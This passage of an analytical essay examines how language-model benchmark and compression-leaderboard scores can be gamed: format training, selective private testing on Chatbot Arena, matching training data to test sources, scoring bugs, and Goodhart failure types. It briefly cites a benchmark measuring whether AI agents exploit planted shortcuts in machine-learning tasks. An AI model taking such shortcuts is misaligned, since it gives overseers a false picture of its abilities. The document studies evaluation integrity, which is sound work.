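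Training on the style of a test can change rankings much more than leaks do. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 56 base models. Those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on the academic exam MMLU, and 19 on GSM8K, than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 mathematics problems. This fine-tuning changed a model's rank by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

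The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared, without any fine-tuning, when the researchers stopped listing the answer options and instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each written-out answer. The newer models had mainly become better at multiple-choice exams. They had the same advantage on two other benchmarks only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format.

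These results are compatible with Xiao and Cheng's. Paraphrasing an exam question keeps its format, so a model that has practised the format does well on both versions. Replacing a benchmark's questions every month does not remove this advantage either, because the format stays the same.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a similar effect with data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data brought limited benefits on other tasks.

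Singh and colleagues also report that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard. To measure the benefit of testing many versions, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

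Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good models beats their average by about two standard deviations, so a developer could gain about 20 points through luck alone.

Submitting identical copies of a model to a compression test would gain almost nothing, because the same weights get practically the same score on the same text. Variants from separate training runs would score slightly differently. If large models varied as much between runs as the small ones in Parameter Golf, the best of 27 would gain about 0.03 percentage points of compression rate, enough to pass a model with a similar score.

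But a developer can make that choice only by trying the variants on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as one way information about a test leaks. If the evaluator collects the text after the weights are public, developers can choose only by scores on older text, and any part of those scores that was due to luck will not carry over to the new text.

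A bug in the scoring code can distort a compression score more than an accuracy score. Marking one answer wrongly changes accuracy by one question, while a wrong probability formula can lower the number of bits counted for every token. An absurdly low compression score is easy to spot, but a modest false gain can look like progress because nobody knows how far ordinary text can be compressed.

Developers can also leave out unfavourable information. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public statistics on the overlap between training and test data. With compression scores, developers can also choose the text, the context length and how to treat document boundaries. For instance, Qwen's developers could claim a better score than Gemma-4-31B, the overall leader in July, by reporting only the results on scientific papers. Publishing the weights removes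 much of this freedom because anyone can then score the model on other text.

### Matching the training data to the test

Apart from building a better model, the main legitimate way to improve a compression score is to train on more text from the test's sources. *Uncheatable Eval* names its sources publicly, and a developer can benefit from training on them without leaked test data, because next month's BBC articles will resemble last year's.

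This kind of matching works well for task benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to a benchmark's practice questions and trains on the closest matches. In experiments with more than 500 models, the selected documents gave the same results as a strong standard dataset with less than half the computation. Models tuned to the benchmarks did worse on broader capabilities, while those tuned to 39 other, varied benchmarks remained competitive on the original ones.

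Choosing training text to suit some benchmarks can affect others unevenly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) chose text to suit seven benchmarks, then chose it again to suit three others. The switch lowered accuracy on the original seven, but the text chosen for those seven had helped with the other three about as much as text chosen specifically for them.

Training on text similar to the test text should improve a compression score at least as readily as a task benchmark score, because training directly reduces log loss. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a model trained on a general web collection had a 13% lower loss on that kind of text than a similar model trained on educational pages. By comparison, the two best models in the July results differ by only 4%.

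A developer could also exploit the mix of categories, since ten of the 14 are technical. Suppose the developers of Mistral-Small-24B, which came fourth with 6.28%, trained it on more technical material. If this improved all ten technical categories by 4% and worsened the other four by 4%, the overall score would fall to about 6.21% and the model would move up to second. The gain is fairly small because the four general categories have higher compression rates and so contribute more than a third of the total.

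Existing models differ in this way. The table gives compression rates for two models with about 7 billion parameters each and nearly identical overall scores.

| Category | Llama-2-7B | Falcon3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.59 | 7.60 |
| News | 8.23 | 8.98 |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 8.98 | 12.74 |
| Mathematics papers | 7.47 | 6.52 |
| C++ | 4.66 | 4.24 |

The two models have different strengths, which the average does not show. Model size accounts for about 94% of the variation between models on biology papers but only 59% on non-English encyclopedia articles, probably because developers include very different amounts of non-English text in their training data.

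Tan and colleagues found a similar split between technical and general text across all 80 models. Models that did better than expected on scientific papers usually did so on code too (a correlation of 0.838), but doing better than expected on code was unrelated to doing so on news (−0.015).

The paper explains "expected" in two different ways. The text says the researchers adjusted for each model's overall score, but a figure caption says they adjusted for the model's size. The mostly positive correlations fit the caption better. Adjusting for overall score should have produced more negative correlations, because a model that beats its own average on some texts must fall below it on others.

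If the researchers adjusted only for size, the result for code and news is more striking. Better training would normally improve both, so something must have offset that improvement, most likely the choice of training data. But developers have good commercial reasons to favour code and science, so the pattern is not evidence that any of them was trying to improve its score on the compression leaderboard.

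Whether such matching counts as gaming depends on what the model learns from it. Training on more GitHub code should improve programming as well as prediction of GitHub files, whereas learning the BBC's house style improves compression of BBC articles but adds little other capability. An evaluator could distinguish the two by testing each model on the announced source and on a similar unannounced one, such as another broadcaster's news. If a model is tuned to the BBC, its compression score should worsen more than its rivals' scores when the source changes.

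Another option is to fine-tune every model on the same recent sample from the test's sources, then score them all on later text. For task benchmarks, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar method that needs no task-specific training data and brought the rankings on two mathematics tests closer together. Fine-tuning every model would make a compression test require more compute, and the score would measure both what a model already knew and how well it adapts.

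### Which Goodhart failures have occurred

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens whenever a measure is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be good, but rarely the best. In the simplest model, the score is

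$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

where *G* is the goal. Selecting the highest *M* also selects for lucky noise. If compression and MMLU accuracy have a correlation of about 0.88, a model two standard deviations better than average at compression should on average be about 1.76 better on MMLU. This failure has certainly occurred for compression, since no published correlation is perfect, but it is mild, and readers can allow for it by expecting a leading model to be slightly less exceptional than its score.

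*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise follows a normal distribution. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A valid score on new text leaves little room for such errors, because the text's entropy limits how low the average can go. Faulty scoring code removes that limit, and the lowest scores claimed in Parameter Golf were invalid.

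Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the target no longer holds. Compression has shown a mild case, in which a straight line related compression to programming ability among earlier models, but researchers needed a curve once they included stronger ones. A more serious breakdown among the most capable models is conjecture. As models improve, further gains in compression might come mostly from difficult reasoning, which would make the score more informative, or from predicting trivial details of the text, which would make it less informative.

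Causal failure occurs when an action changes the measure without changing the goal in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which does not improve their learning. Parameter Golf's scoring faults and leaked text are clear examples in compression. Weight decay is a less obvious one. In experiments, the setting that gave the lowest loss often produced a model that learned less from later fine-tuning.

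Adversarial failure requires someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's. Parameter Golf is partial evidence that this can happen with compression scores, because participants wanted to win and invalid methods spread among them, though many people copied those methods without realising they were faulty. Adversarial failure remains conjecture for large models. No developer is publicly known to have tuned a large model to a compression leaderboard, but this is weak evidence of resistance because a high place on one currently brings little publicity or money. Chatbot Arena shows how developers behave when a ranking matters commercially.

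*Leaderboard Incentives* models this competition as a game and proves that it has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks, meaning that whatever the developers do, at least one could gain by changing its strategy. If the evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same material before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality. A compression leaderboard that became commercially important might need the same safeguard, because collecting new text would not stop developers from tuning their models to the sources of that text.
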